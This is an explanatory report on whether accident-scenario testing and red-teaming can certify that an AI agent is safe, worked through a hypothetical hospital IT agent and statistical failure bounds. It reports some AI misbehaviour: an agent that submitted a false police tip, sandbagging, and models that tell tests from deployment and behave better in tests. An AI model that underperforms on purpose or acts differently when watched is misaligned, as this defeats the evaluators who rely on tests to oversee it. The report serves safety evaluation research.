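# Can accident-scenario testing certify that an AI system is safe to release?

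## What it means to certify that something will not happen

Before a developer releases an AI system, its staff, and sometimes outside testers, run the system through constructed situations and record what it does. In an accident scenario, something has already gone wrong, such as a server failing or a person giving a muddled instruction, and the testers watch whether the system then causes harm. In other tests, they pose as criminals and ask the system for help. If the harmful behaviour does not appear, the result is negative. The developer usually wants to tell customers and regulators more than this, namely that the system will not cause a stated harm once people are using it, or will do so no more often than a stated rate. This is a negative safety claim. Because the results come from past tests, the developer needs an argument for why they support a claim about future use.

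The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, says that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Suppose a hospital wants to put its computers under the control of an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools and takes actions with little human oversight. The agent would have administrator access, which would let it restart servers, delete files, change passwords and disconnect machines from the network. The developer first tests it in 500 simulated emergencies on a copy of the hospital's network, including failed disks, power cuts during backups and malware outbreaks. The testers count an action as harmful if it would have cut staff off from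 patient records or stopped equipment that patients depend on. The agent takes no harmful action in any of the 500 simulations. The hospital's managers now have to decide whether to switch it on.

### Three sources of harm

The hospital agent could cause harm in three ways. It might do something nobody intended, such as deleting a folder of scans it mistook for temporary files while clearing a full disk. A person might make a mistake when using it. For example, a technician might type the wrong server name, and the agent would wipe that server as instructed. Or someone might misuse it on purpose, such as a thief who uses a stolen password to order it to lock every file in the building.

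Unintended actions already happen on routine tasks. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and several other actions, but did not mention forms. The incident involved no attack on the system and no typing error. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

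Researchers classify AI harms in different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing that it will, from misalignment, where it knowingly goes against the developer's intent. Both count as unintended actions by the system, since neither the developer nor the user meant them to happen. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a line that needed maintenance. The paper has no separate category for user error, but *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) counts cases where users take a system outside its intended scope as unintentional harms. The boundary between the agent's error and the user's is unclear anyway. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published descriptions of AI risks, sorts them by who caused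 the harm and whether they meant to. Its entries on malicious use consistently name humans acting on purpose, whereas those on over-reliance and unsafe use attribute the harm to people and AI systems alike.

Testers use constructed situations for all three sources because the apparatus is the same: a copy of the network, a situation, and a log of what the agent did. The evidence is weaker when there is an adversary, because a thief looks for exactly what the testers forgot to simulate, while the way a disk fails doesn't depend on what they forgot. Shah and colleagues therefore hold that where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can reduce risk drastically, and should work about as well for AI systems' mistakes as for people's.

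This is probably the best reason to hope that accident testing could certify something, but it covers less than it seems to. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm that significantly damages humanity, and they concede that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because they set that threshold so high. A hospital worries about much smaller harms. They also list keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes as a precaution, which is hard to reconcile with putting an agent in charge of a hospital network. And their reasoning about mistakes does not extend to misalignment, where the adversary is the system under test.

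### Three meanings of "it will not happen"

The claim that the agent will not lock the hospital out of its records could mean that it lacks the skill or access to do so, that it can but will not, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Those safeguards might include backups beyond its reach and a rule that a person must approve every mass deletion. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the corresponding arguments inability, trustworthiness and control. It adds deference, in which people rely on credible AI advisers, for systems too complex for humans to judge. Each claim needs its own kind of test, and a good result on one may provide almost no evidence for another.

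To support a claim that a system is unable to cause a particular harm, testers must try hard to draw out the most it can do, using better prompts, more tools, further training or more time. This is called elicitation. Since testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, they often use a proxy task, a safe stand-in chosen so that failing it implies failing the dangerous one. In the standard argument that Clymer and colleagues lay out, a team lists ways of causing harm, designs proxy tasks around them, trains the model specifically for those tasks, and checks whether it still fails. The 500 emergencies provide little evidence of inability, because nobody in them was trying to get the agent to do damage. For many harms, the hospital could not claim inability anyway, because an administrator needs abilities that can also cause harm, such as deleting files.

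Accident scenarios bear most directly on the claim that the agent can cause harm but will not. Testers put the agent in many different circumstances and watch how it tends to behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes capabilities, which determine what harm a system could do, from propensities, which determine how likely it is to do it. It describes the science of measuring either as being at an early stage.

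Safeguards need red-teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make the system cause or assist harm. According to Shah and colleagues, a developer uses capability tests to learn whether safeguards are necessary and red-teaming to learn whether they are sufficient. They would give the red team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers. In accident testing, the testers can similarly issue the harmful command themselves, as though the agent had blundered, and see whether the approval rule catches it. This is useful because the rule remains untested if the agent never blunders, even after five hundred emergencies.

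### From clean tests to safe use

Spelled out for the hospital, the inference runs like this:

1. In 500 simulated emergencies the agent took no harmful action.
2. Five hundred is enough to rule out an unacceptable failure rate in emergencies like the simulated ones.
3. The emergencies that the hospital will really have are like the simulated ones.
4. The tests drew out what the agent can do, so no dangerous ability will show itself for the first time in use.
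5. Therefore the agent will cause harm in use no more often than the stated rate.

The first statement is an observation, but the other three are assumptions, and any of them can be false even if the observation is true.

Rare failures can go unseen when there are too few tests. An agent that errs in one emergency out of 2,000 will probably get through 500 without an error. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that cause such errors and are too rare to appear in the testers' sample but common enough to come up once a system is in use.

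A test can miss failures if its conditions differ from real use. For example, a test copy of a network may lack the twenty-year-old laboratory machine that crashes when anyone restarts its server. Representative tests, which closely match the situations the system will meet, are hard to design for general-purpose AI because people use it for so many things. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) goes further and treats it as infeasible to list all of an AI system's hazards before operation, which is where engineers usually start. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the tests missed a change that users would have met. The setting can also change after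 a sound test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a system that is assessed under restricted access and later connected to more powerful tools or offered to different users.

**Tests can fail to draw out what a system can do.** *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a benchmark. Another team then gave the same model a better harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. The 5% had badly understated the model's ability. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that experimenters have observed this, and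 that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

Weak elicitation is a problem for accidents as well as misuse. If the hospital upgrades the harness after six months, an agent that never found a route to the pharmacy's dispensing machines in the tests might find one while trying to repair something else, without anyone intending harm.

So more testing does not solve every problem. Running 50,000 emergencies on the same copy of the network, with the same harness, would largely make up for the shortage of tests, but not for the missing laboratory machine.

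### Finding a danger and ruling one out

When a system breaks into a test server, the testers know that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as a lower bound. They learn much less from a failure, because the system might have succeeded with another prompt, another tool or a little more training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a system can do, and that more thorough testing with current methods will not change this.

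External reviewers made a similar objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they set out a deliberately opposing case, arguing that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, whereas the claim was that the model lacked an internal capability. In their view, behavioural tests alone are not enough to justify a high-stakes release of a model whose workings nobody can inspect.

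Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion seems too strong, since taken literally it would rule out every claim that a model lacks an ability. They themselves accept that for misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, which is possible in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations manage it. Clymer and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of inability when a model still fails a proxy task after training on human demonstrations of that task, at least for the strategies the demonstrations contain. Evidence of absence therefore exists in degrees, and a claim that covers more situations needs more of it. A developer has some hope of supporting the claim that "this version of the agent, in this hospital, with these tools, will cut staff off from records less often than a stated rate over the next year", because it covers far fewer situations than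 "this agent is safe", which covers every situation that could arise.

### What certification adds to testing

Testing and certifying are different acts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. Certification starts from a specified requirement, which is a stated need or expectation. A reviewer decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the thing meets the requirement. If it does, an independent third party with no interest in using the thing issues a statement saying so. If the provider or an outside consultant it controls issues the statement instead, it is called a "declaration".

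On these definitions, the hospital agent has no certificate. Its developer has a log of 500 tests and could at most make a declaration. Even then, somebody would first have to specify what the agent must not do, how often would be too often, and which version and setting the declaration covers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a requirement in its sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. The system is initially presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

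After issuing a certificate, the certifying body can also repeat its checks, suspend the certificate, or withdraw it when what it certified no longer meets the requirement. ISO/IEC adds that the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. A certificate is valuable because a named body has judged that a stated requirement is met, and others can hold that body to account if its judgement proves wrong.

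AI developers are some way from this kind of certification. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. Existing certificates for AI products attest to other things. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes one from the British Standards Institution that covers how well a company identifies, controls and manages a product's risks. A company could earn it even if no one had established how often the product causes a particular harm.

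OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from within. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that no standards exist for such embedded evaluations. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It is at least debatable whether assessors working on such terms are independent in ISO/IEC's sense. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could in time supply both a written requirement and someone other than the developer to judge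 whether it is met.

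## How much a run of clean tests can prove

The hospital agent got through 500 simulated emergencies without taking a harmful action. Statisticians can calculate how often such an agent might still cause harm if two assumptions hold. The simulated emergencies have to be a random sample of the kind the hospital will really have, and they have to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. Even if they hold, 500 clean tests prove less than most people would expect.

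### The rule of three

Suppose the agent causes harm in a fraction p of emergencies. Its chance of getting through n emergencies safely is (1 − p)^n. An agent that causes harm once in 50 emergencies has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of getting through 500 safely, so after a clean run of 500 the developer can dismiss a failure rate that high. An agent that causes harm once in 2,000 has a 78% chance of getting through the same 500, so the clean run does very little to rule out that rate.

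Somewhere between these two is a failure rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance. This is the upper confidence bound at 95%, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that level of confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 500 this comes to 0.597%, or one emergency in 167. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. For the hospital, the rule gives 3/500, or 0.6%.

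Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and reports that regulators require its use in such cases. The numerator depends on the desired confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for any level. At 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6, which raises the hospital's bound to 0.92%.

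The bound can be far above the true rate. Thirty clean tests give a bound of about 10% whether the agent is careless or perfect, because the bound reflects how few tests were run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact version of the method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to language models, and notes that the lower bound is zero when no harmful output appears. The hospital therefore knows only that the rate is probably between zero and one in 167.

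Having 95% confidence that an agent is good enough does not mean there is a 95% probability that it is. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give an example with 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect. A series of tests catches 95% of the faulty ones, so 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 perfect ones. A tester could report 95% confidence in each of these 690 programs, yet only 29% of them are perfect. The confidence level reflects only how well the tests catch faulty programs. To get the probability that a program is sound, one also has to know how common sound programs were before testing, and nobody has a good figure for that for AI agents.

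### From a failure rate to a number of accidents

Suppose the hospital has about three emergencies a week, or 150 a year. At the upper bound, the agent would take an average of 0.9 harmful actions a year, with a 59% chance of at least one in the first year. If the developer sells the agent to 200 similar hospitals, it will handle 30,000 emergencies a year and, at that bound, take about 180 harmful actions. Even if the true rate is one in 2,000, there will be about 15 a year.

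*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication for chatbots, with the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability per query. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in the number of failures they would produce at scale. In the paper's experiments, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, so which model looks worse depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. The hospital should likewise decide before it sees the results whether, for instance, a two-minute loss of access to records is a harmful action.

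The same calculation can give the number of clean tests a developer needs. If the hospital will accept one harmful action in ten years, the rate must be below one in 1,500, and the developer needs about 4,500 clean tests to support that at 95% confidence. If the limit is one harmful action in ten years across all 200 hospitals, the developer needs about 900,000.

### Failures too rare to wait for

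For some systems, the testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which is in the range engineers demand of life-critical systems. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure is too little to give a good estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence.

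Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, because testers can supply the inputs much faster than they would arrive in use. A flight control computer processes ten or more inputs every second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail in a 10-hour mission, while a system that receives one input a day has hardly any. If testers can feed the slower system an input every tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls to 1.32 years. For a system that receives one input a month, it falls to 16 days.

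Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much. The designer cannot choose how often a flight control computer needs input, and slow systems usually take longer to process each input, which cancels the gain. Someone also has to judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

The exception matters more for AI agents than it did for aircraft software. In 1993 Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system at once. The hospital agent handles only three emergencies a week, but its developer can test as many copies as the computing budget allows. If a simulated emergency takes 20 minutes, 1,000 copies running at once can complete 72,000 a day. At that rate, three million clean tests, enough to support a failure rate of one in a million per emergency, would take six weeks.

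Their caveat about judging answers still applies. If a person needs ten minutes to read each log, three million logs take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working full time for a year, so the developer would have to automate the job. Bertolino and Strigini use "oracle" to mean whatever judges whether a test succeeded, and they note that automated oracles usually check only some of the conditions for correct behaviour, so some failures pass. If the hospital's oracle detects only half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

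Copying an agent is also much easier than inventing three million different emergencies. Running the same power cut 1,000 times mostly measures how the agent behaves in that power cut.

AI developers also keep changing their systems. If a test reveals a fault and the developer fixes it, Bertolino and Strigini hold that testing must start again, since nobody can be sure that an individual fix made the program better. The same reasoning applies to an updated model or a new harness. But a developer who restarts often enough may get a clean run by chance. Suppose 14 successive versions of the hospital agent each fail, on average, once in 167 emergencies. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean run of 500, so there is about an even chance that at least one will have one. If the developer reports only that run, the hospital will see a bound of 0.6% with no sign that the other 13 versions existed.

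### What to expect after a clean period

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long one can expect a program to keep working after a period without failures. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the probability that a program will run for a further time t after a clean period t₀ is:

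t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

After its 500 clean tests, the hospital agent has about an even chance of handling the next 500 emergencies without harm. That many emergencies occur in a little over three years at one hospital, or in six days across 200 hospitals. The probability that all 200 hospitals go a full year without harm is 500 in 30,500, or 1.6%.

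The developer may not start from complete ignorance, having built similar agents before and having good reasons to think this one careful. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a stronger starting belief gives a better answer, but they show that the answer then depends almost entirely on that belief. To reach an even chance of a million clean hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. They admit that their choice of "complete ignorance" is debatable, but no reasonable alternative would make a thousand hours of testing enough.

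Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so each later repair improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

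### How far a clean result should change one's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the tests that AI developers publish. This single-author preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur claims no new mathematics, but the paper is useful because it works out what a clean result supports at different failure rates.

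Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the hospital agent fails either once in 100 emergencies or once in 200. A clean run of 500 tests has a probability of 0.66% in the first case and 8.2% in the second, so it shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 12, which is strong evidence. The same run is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. If the agent fails either once in 1,000 emergencies or once in 2,000, the probabilities are 61% and 78%, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely before the tests should now give the lower one a probability of 56%.

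The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts with even odds, needs the odds to shift a hundredfold. Kaur calculates how many independent clean tests different standards require. The rows about odds always compare the stated failure rate with half that rate.

| Standard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
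|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system failing at the stated rate has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The hospital's 500 tests meet the first three standards at a rate of one in 100, and none at any lower rate. The largest of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to meet every standard at one in 100, only the weakest at one in 1,000, and none at lower rates.

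Kaur also derives a failure rate below which no feasible benchmark can certify a system. If developers can run at most 100,000 independent tests, and the odds must shift at least twofold, the limit is about one failure in 72,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility, which seems too strong, since the limit depends on the assumed maximum number of tests. A million independent tests would lower it to one in 720,000, but even then the true rate for rare and catastrophic harms could be lower. Kaur does not claim to know the rate for any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, and advises developers who suspect it is below the limit to rely on other evidence.

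The sample sizes in the table are correct, but one of Kaur's main claims needs qualifying. Kaur claims that a clean result outweighs a single observed failure above a certain failure rate, which is roughly one in 750 for a suite of 520 prompts. But at a rate of one in 100, a system would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and a system with half that rate would produce between two and three, so seeing just one is also evidence for the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper, although the abstract gives the impression that the two results point in opposite directions. They do so only up to a rate of about one in 375, so a clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only in the narrow band between one in 750 and one in 375.

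### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent tests. Test writers often start from a few templates and vary the details, and a system that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of versions per template and ρ measures how closely their results agree. If the hospital's 500 emergencies came from 20 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 500 tests are then equivalent to about 147 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and that a proper analysis would model the dependence directly.

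Published results often leave out the information readers need to make the correction. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad, which is the number that matters to users because they receive individual responses. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no information on how far the trials depended on one another.

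In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when test results justify concluding that a model's true success rate is below a threshold, such as one success in 1,000 attempts. They apply their method to published evaluations and find that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

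They also show that sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed. The evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough in either direction, following a rule fixed in advance. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. That would help with a six-week test, but not much when the shortfall is a factor of 100.

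Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once, which raises the required number of trials again. If a developer checks 20 independent kinds of harm at 95% confidence each, and every true rate is exactly at its threshold, the developer has a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 20 checks. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, and the hospital's bound for each kind of harm rises to 1.2%.

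### Whether the tests could have caught the failure

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a drug trial reports no harm. The first is how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and the second is how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the second question.

Kaur makes the first question precise with two probabilities, the chance that a test procedure draws harm out of a dangerous system and the chance that it draws harm out of an acceptable one. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. If the red team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Red teams usually report their attack success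 rate, the share of attempts that worked, which could be 90% in both cases.

The same can happen in accident scenarios. If testers write an emergency in which every available action cuts somebody off from patient records, a careful agent will fail about as often as a careless one. The testers will learn little from either result, even though the scenario looks severe.

One test with a procedure that discriminates well can provide as much evidence as many routine tests. By Kaur's figures, one campaign by the better red team provides as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000, though the success rates are invented for illustration. According to one caption, the evidence from one campaign by the better team and from five by the weaker team differs by two orders of magnitude. This is a mistake, because the paper's own figures are almost equal, at 3.17 and 2.92 bits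 (one bit is a twofold shift in the odds). Per campaign, the better team provides about five times as much evidence, which is still a good reason to prefer it.

These numbers hold only if testers count trials correctly. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each building on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone, ideally a different person, to start afresh. Kaur thinks the most likely way for a developer to misuse the method in its own favour is to count each prompt as a separate trial.

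To learn how often a procedure catches a dangerous system, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the dangerous capability. For the hospital, this could be an older agent that locked staff out of their records elsewhere. If the older agent also passes all 500 simulated emergencies, the tests cannot detect that kind of failure, and the new agent's clean result is no evidence against it. If the older agent fails some of them, testers can use its results to adjust the new agent's bound. Suppose it caused harm in one real emergency in 20 but only one simulated emergency in 200. The tests then catch about a tenth of the failures that occur in real use, so the new agent's bound rises from 0.6% to 6%, assuming its failures are as hard to catch as the older agent's.

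That last assumption is the weak point of positive controls. If the new agent recognises tests and behaves better in them while the control does not, the procedure will look more reliable than it is. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect those models.

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1990s as "testability". Bertolino and Strigini define it as the probability that a test will expose a faulty program, given a stated way of choosing inputs and a stated oracle, the means of judging whether outputs are correct. If testability is high, a run of clean tests is good evidence that the program has no faults and so will never fail. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of being fault-free before testing. If each test has a one in 100 chance of exposing a faulty program, 1,000 clean tests raise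 the chance that the program is fault-free to over 99.9%. If each test has only a one in 10,000 chance, 1,000 clean tests raise it to about 11%.

Nobody had a reliable way to measure testability. Engineers tried planting faults in programs and counting how many the tests found, but planted faults tend to be simple, while the real ones in large programs are often subtle mismatches between parts. A similar doubt applies when a developer trains a model to misbehave in order to check whether the tests catch it. It is also hard to see how a large language model could ever be fault-free in the sense the argument requires.

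Bertolino and Strigini suggest that testers look inside a program for errors that have not yet caused a failure. They prefer this to other researchers' advice to design programs that fail more readily when they contain a fault, so that tests would reveal it. They consider that advice dangerous because any fault the tests miss will then cause more failures in use. Their suggestion also suits AI agents. In the hospital's simulations, testers could count near misses, such as a command to delete patient records that failed only because the agent had mistyped the folder name. An agent with no harmful actions and 40 near misses is a worse candidate for release than one with neither, although both have the same upper bound.

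### Tests that do not represent real use

Suppose that 5% of the hospital's real emergencies involve the old laboratory machine that is missing from the test network, and that the agent causes harm in every one of them. The agent would then take seven or eight harmful actions a year. The developer could run 50,000 simulated emergencies without a single failure and calculate an upper bound of 0.006% on the rate of harm, when the true rate is more than 800 times higher.

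A more honest bound includes the emergencies that the tests leave out. If u is the share of real emergencies that resemble nothing in the tests, and the agent might cause harm in all of them, the bound becomes:

u + (1 − u) × 3/n

With u at 5% and 500 tests, this bound is 5.6%. With 50,000 tests it is still just over 5%, and it can never fall below 5%, because more tests shrink only the second term. The hospital would do better to reduce u, for instance by comparing the simulations with its own records. If it checked a random sample of 300 past emergencies and found that the tests covered every kind, the rule of three would put u below 1%, as long as future emergencies are like past ones. The combined bound would then be about 1.6%, with somewhat less than 95% confidence because either part could be wrong.

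Without some link between the tests and real use, clean tests put no upper bound on harm in use. Kaur proves this by supposing that all the harm occurs in situations that almost never come up in the tests but almost always come up in use. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about capabilities: a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set.

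Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing and common in use. If testers can expect to meet the condition only a handful of times or fewer in the whole test, they cannot reliably estimate the risk from inputs and outputs alone. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help unless the testers know something about how use will differ from testing. This worst-case result does not show that today's models contain such conditions, but the laboratory machine is an ordinary example of one arising without anyone deliberately hiding it.

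Kaur compared two widely used suites of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two methods, the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A clean result on these suites therefore cannot support a claim about everyday use. The difference is not necessarily a fault, because the designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

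Representative testing is possible in some settings. Littlewood and Strigini cite an industrial case in which engineers designed tests to match real use, and later operation confirmed the predictions from those tests. They add that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. This favours testing for one hospital over testing for hospitals in general, but it also means the developer cannot simply reuse the first hospital's 500 tests for the other 199.

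Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and argue that testing cannot establish reliability because there are too many possible inputs. They borrow this argument from the philosophers of computing John Symons and Jack Horner, who call the problem the "path-complexity catastrophe". Even simple programs have too many possible routes through their code for anyone to test them all. If an emergency at the hospital depended on only 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a backup was running, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. At 72,000 simulations a day, the developer would need more than 40,000 years to try each one once. With ten times as many copies of the agent, the developer could cover only three more conditions in the same time.

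Testers cannot run every possible emergency, but the rule of three doesn't require them to. A random sample of 500 emergencies gives the same bound whether there are a thousand possible emergencies or a trillion, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The number of possible emergencies matters because a large number makes a random sample hard to obtain. Spelda and Stritecky note that any estimate from a limited set of tests depends on an assumption about how errors are spread over the untested cases, and testers cannot check that assumption by running every case.

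The number of possible situations matters most when there is an attacker. The rule of three applies to situations that arise by chance, but a thief with a stolen password chooses commands deliberately. If one sequence of commands in a trillion makes the agent lock every file in the hospital, 500 random tests will almost certainly miss it, and so will 50 million. A thief who finds that sequence can use it at every hospital that runs the agent.

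## Evidence that does not rest on counting tests

The rule of three does not use near misses or prior knowledge about the agent. Researchers have tried to learn more by measuring how close a system comes to failing, combining test results with experts' prior beliefs, proving mathematically that a failure cannot happen, and examining a model's internal workings.

### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

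A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand harmless replies and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

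Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing harm, which testers can estimate even if it is tiny. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and use them to forecast the highest one among many more prompts. They first convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect that the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, will lie on a straight line. The forecast extends that line.

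For the hospital, suppose that one simulated emergency in 10 has at least a one in 10⁶ chance of ending in harm, and that one in 100 has at least a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line stays straight, it shrinks by a third again each time the number of emergencies grows tenfold. Together, 200 hospitals have 30,000 emergencies in a year. The worst of these would have about a one in 29 chance of ending in harm, even though the agent might have passed every test.

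Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

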